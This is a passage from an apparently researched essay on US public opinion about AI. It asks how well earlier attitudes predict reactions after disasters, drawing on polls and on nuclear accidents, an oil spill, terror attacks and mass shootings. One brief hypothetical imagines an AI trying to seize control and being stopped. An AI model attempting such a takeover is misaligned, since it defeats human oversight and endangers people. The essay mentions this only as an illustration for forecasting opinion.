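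Local data centres are the main exception to AI's low salience. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans opposed one in their area, and about two-thirds of those opponents (48 percent of all Americans) were strongly opposed. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents are already organised, so the results may overstate national opposition. But they do show people acting on a view that polls had found to be strongly held.

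A small, committed group can also have outsized influence. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote solely on one of them can swing elections.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason to doubt that a survey answer reflects a settled view. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

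If respondents had been changing their minds gradually, their 1956 answers would have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones. In fact, they matched both about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions on this question and that the others answered more or less at random.

Random answers can't explain the public's preference for caution on AI. When a Fox News poll made voters choose between careful and rapid development, only 2 in 10 chose rapid. People answering at random would split evenly between the two options, so at most 4 in 10 voters could have done so. The other 6 in 10 must have leaned towards caution for some reason, even if only because "careful" sounds sensible.

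John Zaller, another political scientist, proposed a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold many "considerations", or reasons to lean one way or the other, and answer a pollster by averaging the few that come to mind.

Suppose a woman has heard ten things about AI, six bad and four good, and three of them come to mind at random when a pollster calls. She gives a negative answer if at least two of the three are bad. The probability of that is

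$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}\binom{4}{1}+\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{60+20}{120} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A survey respondent might have a two-thirds chance of giving one answer to a question about AI and a one-third chance of giving the other, each time she is asked. If the pollster calls again a month later, the chance that her answer will differ from her first one is 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 44 percent, even though she has learned nothing new.

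Suppose an AI disaster fills the news, so that it is always one of the three things she thinks of. She then needs only one more bad consideration from the other two to answer negatively, and the probability that she does so rises to 87 percent. In a population of people like her, negative opinion would rise by 20 percentage points without anyone revising an earlier belief. Opinion would drift back once the disaster no longer came to mind so easily.

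People's views on military AI seem to work somewhat like this. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 US adults' spoken answers to open-ended questions. When a question mentioned mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, most of what they said about AI in war was negative. But when another described the US military using AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality expressed support. Each question brought different considerations to mind. However, the survey didn't randomise the questions, so their order could explain some of the difference.

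### Strong and weak attitudes

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists argument and guides behaviour. People with strong attitudes tend to consider the subject important, feel certain of their view and know a lot about the subject. Strong attitudes also tend to be accessible, meaning that they come to mind quickly, which researchers often measure by timing people's answers.

By these standards, many attitudes to AI look weak. Few voters consider AI a priority, and many know little about it. Most people in the Slingshot Strategies survey didn't know enough about particular AI companies to tell them apart. In the spring YouGov survey, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but 30 percent weren't sure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. So people often have a general preference about regulation but no view on the policies lawmakers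 are debating.

Pollsters seldom ask people how certain they are of their views, and national polls rarely report how quickly respondents answer. Whether people name AI without being prompted is a crude measure of how easily their views on it come to mind, and hardly anyone names it.

Weakly held attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. The correlation was considerably higher for attitudes that were certain, stable, easy to call to mind or based on direct experience. If the correlations for strong and weak attitudes are equally far from the average, the gap Kraus found between them implies values of roughly 0.53 and 0.20. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in behaviour that attitudes account for, which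 is about 28 percent for strong attitudes and 4 percent for weak ones.

A second meta-analysis, *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006), also found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall. These studies mostly cover ordinary circumstances, not the aftermath of a disaster, but they suggest that general worry about AI would be a poor predictor of who would join a protest or stop using a chatbot. Strong opposition to a local data centre would be a better predictor.

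People with weakly held views on AI can still react strongly to something AI does. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had created and publicly shared sexualised images of women and children. Outrage and disgust were the most common response, at 34 percent, and the reaction was shared across groups that usually disagree. Thirteen percent said they hadn't heard of the incident, so they couldn't have had an earlier opinion of it, but most people already have firm views about the sexual exploitation of children. After an AI disaster, people's attitudes to the kind of harm involved might predict their reactions better than their attitudes to AI do.

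### How noise hides carry-over

Noisy answers also make carry-over, the link between a person's attitudes before and after an event, look weaker than it is. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.6, the other 40 percent is noise, such as misread questions, careless clicks and whatever happened to come to mind. If the noise in one poll is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

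$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{before}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{after}}}$$

If both polls have a reliability of 0.6, the square root of the product of their reliabilities is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.6$, so the pollster would observe a correlation of only 0.6 even if the true correlation were 1. An observed correlation of 0.3 would mean a true correlation of 0.5, so the observed figure would understate the carry-over.

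A reliability of 0.6 may not be right for every question about AI. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation for views on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, which is above that limit, so the reliability of that question was probably higher.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), the political scientist Christopher Achen corrected for this kind of error and challenged Converse. He argued that much of the apparent instability came from vague questions, and that people's underlying opinions were far more stable. The correction can't settle that dispute, because invented answers and misunderstood questions both add noise.

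Asking more questions helps in either case. If four questions measure the same attitude, each with a reliability of 0.6 and unrelated errors, their average has a reliability of about 0.86. This raises the highest correlation a pollster could observe from 0.6 to about 0.86. A baseline that uses one question about AI will therefore tend to understate how well earlier attitudes predict later ones.

A disaster could also change how reliable the answers are. If people thought harder about AI afterwards, and this raised the second poll's reliability to 0.8, the limit would be $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.69. Carry-over could then look stronger than in a quiet period, even if true attitudes had changed just as much.

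### Attempts to change people's minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same survey before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

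The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
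| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may be chance. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had heard nothing persuasive might have been more inclined to say they already knew the arguments. That would exaggerate the pattern.

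The event also made people more certain. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 percent. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93 percent and rose only 3 points, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was far from typical. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of voters agreed with the same statement about a global priority. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the book and the study. The study had no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, and the second survey came too soon to show whether the change lasted.

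In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three randomised online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. So a disaster that drew attention to one danger from AI wouldn't necessarily make people worry less about the others.

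Some arguments have little effect. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, hearing the critics' reply hardly changed support for a pause. Mills describes focus groups in which Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, found that some opponents of data centres were unmoved when they learned that the buildings support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked, so they saw no reason to build more data centres.

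Most Americans probably know less about the arguments on AI risk than the Harvard audience did. If other newcomers to these arguments are as easy to persuade as those at Harvard, weeks of news about a disaster could shift national opinion by more than the 6 points seen there. But the newcomers at Harvard had chosen to spend an evening listening, and many other people would pay less attention or hear their own party's version of events.

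### People who use AI and distrust it

In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 49 percent of US adults said they use chatbots, and 71 percent said they expect AI to make their personal information less secure. So at least 20 percent of adults, or two in five chatbot users, must expect this harm and use chatbots anyway.

Many people use chatbots because they find them helpful. In the same survey, 30 percent of all adults (about six in ten chatbot users) said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 percent of adults said chatbots hurt it. Few saw any benefit to their happiness or relationships.

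In the Slingshot Strategies survey, 33 percent of respondents talked about AI in a "concerned but mixed" way, the most common response. They saw its potential but worried about job losses, weak regulation and misinformation. People also gave mixed answers when YouGov asked them to select from a list every feeling that applied to them. They chose nearly three each on average. Fifty-four percent were cautious, 47 percent concerned, 31 percent curious and 23 percent hopeful.

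Part of this apparent contradiction disappears when pollsters ask what people trust AI to do, since someone can sensibly ask a chatbot for a recipe and not want it to judge a court case. In the YouGov survey, 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 percent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

Mixed feelings about AI make opinion easier to shift, because a disaster would remind people of worries they already have. But their positive and negative views may not be equally firm, because users know from experience that a chatbot saves them time, while their worries about AI's effects on society may come mainly from the news. After an AI disaster, many users would probably worry more about these effects but still find their own chatbot useful, unless the disaster involved the kind of system they use.

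## What nuclear and oil accidents show about earlier attitudes

The best test of how well attitudes predict reactions is a survey that happened to question people shortly before a technological disaster and questioned them again afterwards. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022) notes that such studies are scarce. Most are about nuclear power, covering the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, which followed an earthquake and tsunami.

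### Dutch opinion before and after Chernobyl

*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) reports surveys of a sample of Dutch citizens two months before the accident and again one month, six months and 19 months after it.

| Time after Chernobyl | Attitude to nuclear energy | Perceived chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant | Perceived benefits |
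| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | More negative than before | Far higher than before | Unchanged |
| 6 months | Partly recovered | Still rising | Starting to look less likely |
| 19 months | More negative than ever | Higher again | Less likely than before |

An analyst who stopped after six months would have reported that opinion was recovering, but a year later it was more hostile than at any earlier point. The study had no comparison group, so other events in those 19 months may explain some of the later rise in hostility.

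Fear of a catastrophe rose immediately after the accident, while belief in the benefits of nuclear energy declined gradually. The link between fear and overall attitude also grew stronger over time. So the accident seems to have changed both people's opinions and what they based them on.

The same panel shows that asking people afterwards how they used to feel is unreliable. How much people said their attitudes had changed bore little relation to the change Verplanken measured. *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias* (1988) found that many people remembered thinking a nuclear accident less likely than they had said it was before Chernobyl. Only people who enjoy thinking hard were free of this bias. After an AI disaster, some Americans who told a pollster in 2026 that AI might threaten humanity could sincerely say they had never thought so.

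*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* (1990) reports on a Dutch panel of 286 people who were questioned five times between December 1986 and October 1988, starting eight months after the accident. The average attitude was steady, but individuals' attitudes were considerably less stable. Some of that instability must be noise, but noise doesn't explain why supporters of nuclear power had less stable attitudes than opponents.

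A better explanation is ambivalence. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have mixed views of the risks and benefits, and ambivalent people's attitudes were less stable whichever side they were on. How involved people were in the issue made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for ambivalence and attitude. This matters for AI because mixed feelings about it are common even among people who follow the subject closely.

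### Swiss opinion before and after Fukushima

*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports a postal survey of people in German-speaking Switzerland, carried out in autumn 2010 and repeated in March 2011, immediately after Fukushima, and again that October. The 463 people who answered all three times became less accepting of nuclear power, but the average change (the shift in the model) was moderate. Carry-over was high, since the correlations between the surveys were high and people's views before the accident strongly influenced how they later judged plans for more or less nuclear power in the country's energy supply.

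A separate Swiss survey, the Angstbarometer ("fear barometer"), helps show the size of the shift. Each year, about 700 people rate how much they worry about radioactive contamination on a scale from 1 to 10. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports that the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011. The rise is unlikely to be chance, because with simple random samples of that size, the margin of error for the difference would be below 0.5 even if everyone had answered either 1 or 10.

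The Angstbarometer can't measure carry-over, so suppose, for illustration, that $c$ was 0.8. Take one person who began 2 points less worried than the average and another who began 2 points more worried:

$$\text{calm person: } 0.6 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1.0$$

$$\text{worried person: } 0.6 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$$

Given the old average of 5.1, the calm person's worry goes from 3.1 to 4.1 and the worried person's from 7.1 to 7.3. After one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, the calm person is still much calmer than the worried one was before it. This would also be true if $c$ were only 0.6, which would put them at 4.5 and 6.9. Knowing a person's worry in 2010 was more useful for predicting their worry in 2011 than knowing that a disaster had happened in between.

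The small shift mattered more for predicting Swiss policy. In February 2011, 51.2 percent of voters in the canton of Bern had backed a new nuclear plant to replace an old one. When opinion is that evenly split, a net loss of 2 voters in 100 turns a majority into a minority. Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power within months of the accident.

According to Kristiansen and colleagues, Visschers and Siegrist found in a second paper on Fukushima that trust strongly affected how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, which in turn affected whether they accepted it. This was true both before and after the accident, so although people's ratings changed, the way those ratings depended on one another apparently didn't. This fits the idea that people interpret a failure through attitudes they already have, though a link between trust and acceptance doesn't prove that trust came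 first.

*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) used another panel, of 561 people in Switzerland interviewed by telephone about 15 months before Fukushima and 20 months after it. Surprisingly, changes in how people saw the benefits of nuclear power explained why some supporters became opponents. People also saw somewhat more risk than before, but this did not explain the shift to opposition.

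Perhaps supporters had always known that a reactor could melt down and had accepted the risk because the country needed the electricity. By late 2012, the government was planning to do without nuclear power, which made that need less obvious. The Dutch results fit this explanation, since there too people came to see fewer benefits only after they had become more afraid. If this explanation is right, part of what looks like a delayed reaction to a disaster is a reaction to how politicians responded to it.

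### When both sides read the same report

An accident can also push people's opinions further apart. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), the psychologist Scott Plous described experiments in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on how the safeguards had worked and felt reassured, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened at all and felt less safe.

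In the model, this means a $c$ above 1. If two people start 60 points apart and $c$ is 1.2, they end 72 points apart, even if the average hasn't moved. A national poll would not show this widening unless it reported the spread of answers as well as the average.

Experiments on this kind of polarisation often rely on people's own reports of how their views changed, and the Dutch panel gives reason to distrust such reports. Still, similar polarisation seems to have followed a real accident. Kristiansen and colleagues cite a study by Yeo and others (2014), which found that conservatives saw less risk in nuclear power after Fukushima than before it.

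Near misses may differ from catastrophes because they contain good news as well as bad, since a safeguard caught the failure. After a reactor has spread radiation across half a continent, supporters of nuclear power cannot take comfort from the safeguards. They have to find another reason to keep their view, such as the age of the plant or the incompetence of its operators.

After a catastrophe, supporters also have more room to move than opponents, who are already near the end of the scale. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) describes this pattern from an analysis of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Opponents felt confirmed and kept their position, while some supporters turned against nuclear power. That brings the two sides closer together on a poll's scale, which makes $c$ smaller than 1.

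An AI disaster could be of either type. A failed attempt by an AI to seize control, stopped before many people died, would resemble Plous's near misses. AI optimists could say the controls had held, and people who fear AI could say the attempt proved them right. Average opinion might change little while each side became more certain. An AI failure that blacked out a region and killed hundreds of people would leave optimists with much less evidence for their view.

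A real disaster may also turn out smaller than the one people had imagined. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two surveys, one taken just before Chernobyl and one just after. Dread of nuclear power rose, but its perceived severity fell. The samples were very small, so this is weak evidence, but the finding makes sense if some people had pictured an accident as something like a nuclear explosion. People who associate AI risk with human extinction might similarly dread AI more but see it as a less severe risk after a disaster that killed dozens of people.

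### Why the same accident moved countries differently

After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose in every Western country with polls, but by very different amounts. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* gives the figures for West Germany and Britain, and the others come from Hohenemser and Renn. The questions differed between countries, so the size of each rise is more informative than the level of opposition.

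| Country | Opposed before (%) | Opposed soon after (%) | Rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yugoslavia | 42 | 78 | 36 |
| West Germany | 46 (in 1982) | 69 | 23 |
| Britain | 53 | 75 | 22 |
| United States | 43 | 49 | 6 |

Hohenemser and Renn compared the rise in opposition in about ten countries with the average radiation dose people there would receive from the fallout. The correlation was 0.82, and 0.79 when they measured the rise a year after the accident. Most people couldn't have known their dose, but they could follow the news, which reported radiation levels fairly accurately. Countries with more fallout also had more warnings about milk and vegetables, so we can't tell from the correlation which part of the experience changed people's minds.

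People's fears for themselves explain little of their opposition to nuclear energy. In a German survey that Renn describes, 15 percent were convinced that the fallout would damage their health, yet more than 70 percent wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. Most people also barely changed their behaviour. Renn suggests that contradictory official advice left many people angry and confused, and that they directed some of that anger at nuclear power.

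Greece received less fallout than West Germany but had one of the largest rises in opposition. Hohenemser and Renn attribute this to the number of people without an opinion. Before Chernobyl, as many as 30 percent of people in Greece and Yugoslavia answered "don't know" to questions about nuclear power, compared with less than 5 percent in the United States, Finland, West Germany and Britain. But opposition can also rise sharply where few people are undecided. It rose by about 30 points in Finland, which received a lot of fallout.

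National differences after Fukushima are harder to explain. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* analysed a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. Support for nuclear energy fell more in countries that were nearer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors. Whether a country already had nuclear power made no difference, nor did its press freedom. But the survey took place only after the accident, so any measure of change relied on people's memories of their earlier views, and the Dutch studies found such memories unreliable.

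*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* used polls from 1996 to 2016 to test a model that predicts changes in opinion from objective facts about each country. Apart from how much of its energy a country got from nuclear power, those facts explained little. People in different countries can evidently react differently to the same accident, depending on the debate already under way there.

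Some researchers wrongly predicted how a major nuclear accident would affect British opinion. Before Fukushima, researchers described that opinion as "reluctant acceptance", meaning that people would put up with nuclear power if it helped with climate change or energy security. According to a review from the UK Energy Research Centre, some of them warned that a major accident anywhere would change this support dramatically. This was a reasonable forecast, because British opposition had risen by 22 points after Chernobyl. But the Centre's *Where was the 'Fukushima effect'?* reports that opposition in Britain fell after Fukushima, while support collapsed in Japan. Wouter Poortinga, who led the research, said he had expected more of an effect.

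Any negative effect in Britain had disappeared within months, according to a later presentation by Poortinga (2014). It quotes the environmental writer George Monbiot, who had been neutral about nuclear power and announced after the accident, "I now support the technology." He reasoned that a huge earthquake and tsunami had hit an old, badly designed plant, yet nobody was known to have received a lethal dose of radiation. Someone who blames the tsunami and the plant has no reason to think worse of reactors in Britain, where such earthquakes don't happen.

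Germans reacted differently. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, recorded more worry about the environment after Fukushima. The worry eased after the government closed the oldest reactors and committed to closing the rest. Fukushima is about as far from Berlin as from London, but Germany had a long-established anti-nuclear movement and a government that treated the accident as a reason to act.

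### How long the change lasted

After technology accidents, public opinion has taken from a few months to many years to recover, and sometimes it has not recovered.

| Accident | Place | What happened to opinion afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | West Germany, France, Britain | Confidence was back to its old level within a year |
| Three Mile Island | Spain, Italy | People became more sceptical and stayed so |
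| Three Mile Island | United States | People became more critical and stayed so |
| Chernobyl | Western countries | Almost half of the rise in opposition remained after a year |
| Fukushima | Britain | Any negative effect was gone within months |
| Fukushima | Switzerland | Opinion improved only slightly between 2012 and 2014 |

Hohenemser and Renn's account of whose opinions change helps explain the pattern. People who had no opinion before an accident form one and then feel committed to it. Supporters who waver can return to their earlier opinion, and some do once the danger seems remote. Having already taken a positive position partly protects people against bad news, which Renn calls an "inoculation effect."

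In Yugoslavia, opposition to nuclear power rose by 36 points within three months of the accident. Even if everyone who had been undecided turned against it, they would account for only about 30 of those points, so at least 6 must have come from former supporters. A year after the accident, opposition had fallen by 12 points but was still 24 points above its old level. If only 6 points came from former supporters, their return could not explain the whole fall, so either more of them had turned against nuclear power at first or some of the previously undecided people changed their minds again.

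The reaction to one accident can also add to the reaction to an earlier one. Renn reports that 45 percent of Americans would have opposed a nuclear plant in their own neighbourhood in 1976, 60 percent in 1979 and 70 percent in May 1986. But general opposition in the United States rose by only about 6 points after Chernobyl.

*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) found a similar pattern after Fukushima. People's view of the risks had largely recovered, and acceptance had also recovered a great deal among those for whom it had fallen most sharply. But people were still more opposed than before to a nuclear plant in their own city, and much less willing to tolerate further incidents. Polling them only on whether they accepted nuclear power would have missed both changes. It would be worth asking people before an AI disaster how many failures they would tolerate,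 because their tolerance may not recover when their general opinion does.

### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The well leaked for about three months and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. This accident is a useful test of the nuclear findings because it happened in the United States, involved no radiation and concerned a product most Americans bought every week.

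Monthly averages of US polls were flat before the explosion. Opposition to offshore drilling then jumped in April and May, but by August it had fallen to slightly above its earlier level. The share of Americans who called the environment very important to them also jumped, then returned to its earlier level.

The AP/Yahoo election study asked a random panel of US adults about offshore drilling in September 2008, and asked many of them again between mid-September and mid-October 2010.

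| View of offshore drilling | 2008 (%) | 2010 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly favour | 44 | 20 |
| Somewhat favour (the remainder) | 32 | 45 |
| Oppose | 24 | 35 |

Nearly two-thirds of people still favoured drilling a few months after the worst oil spill in the country's history. Strong support had fallen by more than half, but most of the change was to moderate support.

The spill may not explain all of this. Petrol prices were historically high in 2008, and drilling was a theme of that year's presidential campaign. People who considered petrol prices important were then much less likely than others to oppose drilling, but by 2010 that link had weakened by more than half. The monthly polls show that most of the jump had faded by August 2010, so part of the difference between the panel's two interviews probably came from cheaper fuel.

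People's opinions on drilling in 2008 strongly predicted their opinions in 2010. Among people with the same party, ideology and priorities, each step towards opposition on the four-point scale in 2008 roughly tripled the odds of opposing drilling in 2010. The odds were about 26 times as high for people who had strongly opposed drilling as for those who had strongly favoured it. The overall link between earlier and later opinion was even stronger, because party and priorities also shaped what people thought in 2008.

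Yet one of the largest differences in 2010 did not appear in the 2008 interviews. Before the spill, people who lived near offshore drilling and whose local economy depended on oil held much the same views as similar people elsewhere. After it, they were distinctly more supportive of drilling. For a moderate independent in a coastal drilling county who had somewhat favoured drilling in 2008, two more oil jobs per 1,000 in the area lowered the estimated chance of opposing drilling in 2010 by about 17 percentage points. For one who had somewhat opposed it, the reduction was more than 30 points. These estimates probably depend on few respondents, but the pattern makes sense, because the accident and the government's temporary ban on deepwater drilling reminded people that local wages were at stake.

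Living in a county where oil came ashore, however, did not make people more opposed to drilling once their local economy was taken into account. Many of the people who suffered most from the spill also had neighbours who worked in the oil industry.

Politics can move opinion as much as an accident does. An index of Americans' demand for environmental protection from 1974 to 2011 was about 2.5 points higher in years with a major environmental incident, other things being equal, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the index rose by about 3.5 points at once and by 7 points eventually. A forecast of opinion after an AI disaster should therefore allow for the president's party as well as the severity of the disaster.

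### How far these results apply to AI

By the time of Chernobyl, people in most Western countries had been arguing about nuclear power for more than a decade. Opinions on AI are newer. Many of the answers Americans give to polls about AI reflect little thought, and some people change theirs even when no disaster happens. Few decline to answer, though. Only about one in ten gave Quinnipiac no answer when it asked whether AI would do more harm or good, which makes Americans look more like the West Germans of 1986, whose views were settled, than the Greeks, who were undecided. Attitudes before an AI disaster would probably predict attitudes afterward less well than they did in the Swiss research on nuclear power, and more of the change might last, because more people would be forming a real opinion for the first time.

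Daily use, however, may help protect support for AI. People cannot tell whether their electricity came from a reactor, so their belief in the benefits of nuclear power depends on what experts and politicians tell them. Regular users of AI see its benefits for themselves. If Swiss supporters turned against nuclear power mainly because they stopped believing in its benefits, these users should be harder to turn against AI. This protection may not extend to AI systems that people never use themselves, such as those that run infrastructure or weapons.

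Public reaction also depends on what people would have to give up. Switzerland got 38 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, but a gradual phase-out did not threaten immediate blackouts. Americans deciding whether to oppose offshore drilling in 2010 had to consider petrol prices, and most continued to support it. A halt to more powerful AI systems would resemble a ban on new reactors more than the closure of old ones, because people would lose nothing they already use, as they would if today's chatbots were withdrawn. In polls after Chernobyl, opposition to the further development of nuclear power, a comparable policy question, rose by 20 or 30 points in some countries. An AI disaster could therefore raise support for a halt considerably without making people want to give up the AI they already have.

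The nuclear accidents caused less fear in many countries because they happened far away. Britain had no tsunamis like the one at Fukushima, and Western governments could say that their reactors were different from Chernobyl's. The same AI model may be in use in a hundred countries at once, so it would be harder to say that a failure couldn't happen here. But people may not change their minds even if they believe it could. After Chernobyl, about 70 percent of Americans thought a similar accident was possible in the United States, but opposition to nuclear power rose by only about 6 points.

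Economic dependence on the industry is more likely to produce surprises. People living near oil workers showed no unusual support for drilling until the spill put their livelihoods in doubt. A baseline poll might likewise find no difference between people whose local economy depends on AI and everyone else until a disaster leads to calls for a halt. Pollsters could prepare by recording where respondents live and what work they do, even if neither predicts their views on AI today.

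## What attacks, mass shootings and the pandemic show about earlier attitudes

After Fukushima, Swiss people who had been relaxed about nuclear power generally stayed more relaxed than those who had been worried, even though average opinion shifted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, fear brought people with different outlooks closer together on security. Mass shootings may have pushed Democrats and Republicans apart on gun control, though the largest study found that they hardly changed anyone's views. COVID-19 divided Americans by party within weeks, although few had ever thought about how to handle such a virus.

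Earlier opinions would have predicted later ones best on gun control, where most people kept their views. They would have been least useful on COVID-19, where a person's party was a better guide than anything they had previously said about disease.

### Convergence after 11 September

Political psychologists use "authoritarianism" to mean a preference for order, obedience and conformity. They usually measure it with questions about children, such as whether it is more important for a child to be obedient or independent. People who score high tend to favour a tough foreign policy and tighter limits on civil liberties.

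*Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror* (Hetherington and Suhay, 2011) found in two national surveys that people who scored high and low on authoritarianism had more similar views when they felt threatened by terrorism. High scorers held hawkish and restrictive views whether or not they felt threatened, while low scorers held them mainly when they did. Authoritarianism was therefore less useful for predicting the opinions of people who felt threatened.

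In the model of shift and carry-over, this is a $c$ below 1, the same pattern as after nuclear catastrophes.

On 22 May 2017, during a British general election campaign, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The British Election Study was already interviewing about 1,000 people a day, and 48 percent of its 34,464 interviews took place after the bombing. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) reports that the share who named terrorism or a related issue as the country's most important rose from 12 percent before the bombing to 33 percent after it.

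They then compared the views of people who did and did not name terrorism. The table shows the difference, calculated from their estimates, for people at each end of the authoritarianism scale. Views are scored from 0 to 100, and a positive number means people who named terrorism were more conservative.

| View | Lowest authoritarianism | Highest authoritarianism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place themselves on the political right | +9 | +2 |
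| Environmental protection has gone too far | +9 | 0 |
| Government should not fund public housing | +9 | +1 |
| Britain should keep its nuclear-armed submarines | +15 | −2 |
| Controlling immigration matters more than trade access to Europe | +30 | +17 |

On the submarines, for example, the least authoritarian people were 15 points more hawkish if they named terrorism, while the most authoritarian held much the same view either way. The gap between the two groups was therefore 17 points smaller among people who named terrorism.

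The immigration figures are less reliable than the others. Stevens and Banducci counted answers such as "we need to close the borders" as naming terrorism or a related issue, so part of the immigration link comes from how they sorted the answers. All of these figures also compare different people, so some low scorers may have been hawkish already and named terrorism for that reason.

In the British data, alienation from politicians drove the most and least authoritarian people apart, even as fear of terrorism brought them together. Authoritarians dislike discord and want leaders they can respect, so Stevens and Banducci also measured how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders. After the bombing, this distance grew among the most authoritarian people but not among the least. Authoritarians who felt far from the leaders were more conservative than other authoritarians,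 while the least authoritarian people who felt just as distant were less conservative than others like them.

Politicians' behaviour may explain why the second effect appeared in Britain. After 11 September, Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the US Capitol, and trust in government rose to its highest level in decades. *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies* reports that the Senate passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1, and authorised military force by 98 to 0. Large majorities of the public agreed, and 86 percent favoured more surveillance in public places. In Britain in 2017, by contrast, the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, linked the attacks to British foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and newspapers criticised his past relationships with groups such as the Irish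 Republican Army.

### Mass shootings and gun control

Living near a disaster could make its danger feel more real. In the weeks after 11 September, about 75 percent of New Yorkers worried that they or a relative would be the victim of another attack, compared with 31 percent of all Americans. Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, cite these figures as a reason to expect people who live near a mass shooting to become more supportive of gun control.

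To test this, they used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that asked 55,400 Americans in 2010 whether laws on gun sales should be stricter, less strict or unchanged. They measured how far each person lived from the nearest mass shooting since 1966. With other differences held constant, the estimated chance of wanting stricter laws was 32 percent for people who lived farthest away and 39 percent for those with a shooting in their own postal area. The effect did not differ significantly by party.

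This cross-section compares different people at one time, and those near shootings already differed from those farther away. Mass shootings happen slightly more often in liberal, fairly urban places, where support for gun control is higher anyway. Newman and Hartman adjusted for many such differences, but some of these were linked to far larger gaps in support than living near a shooting was. People in areas with the most gun shops were about 40 points less likely to want stricter laws than people in areas with almost none, so a small error in adjusting for local gun culture could produce a false effect of 7 points.

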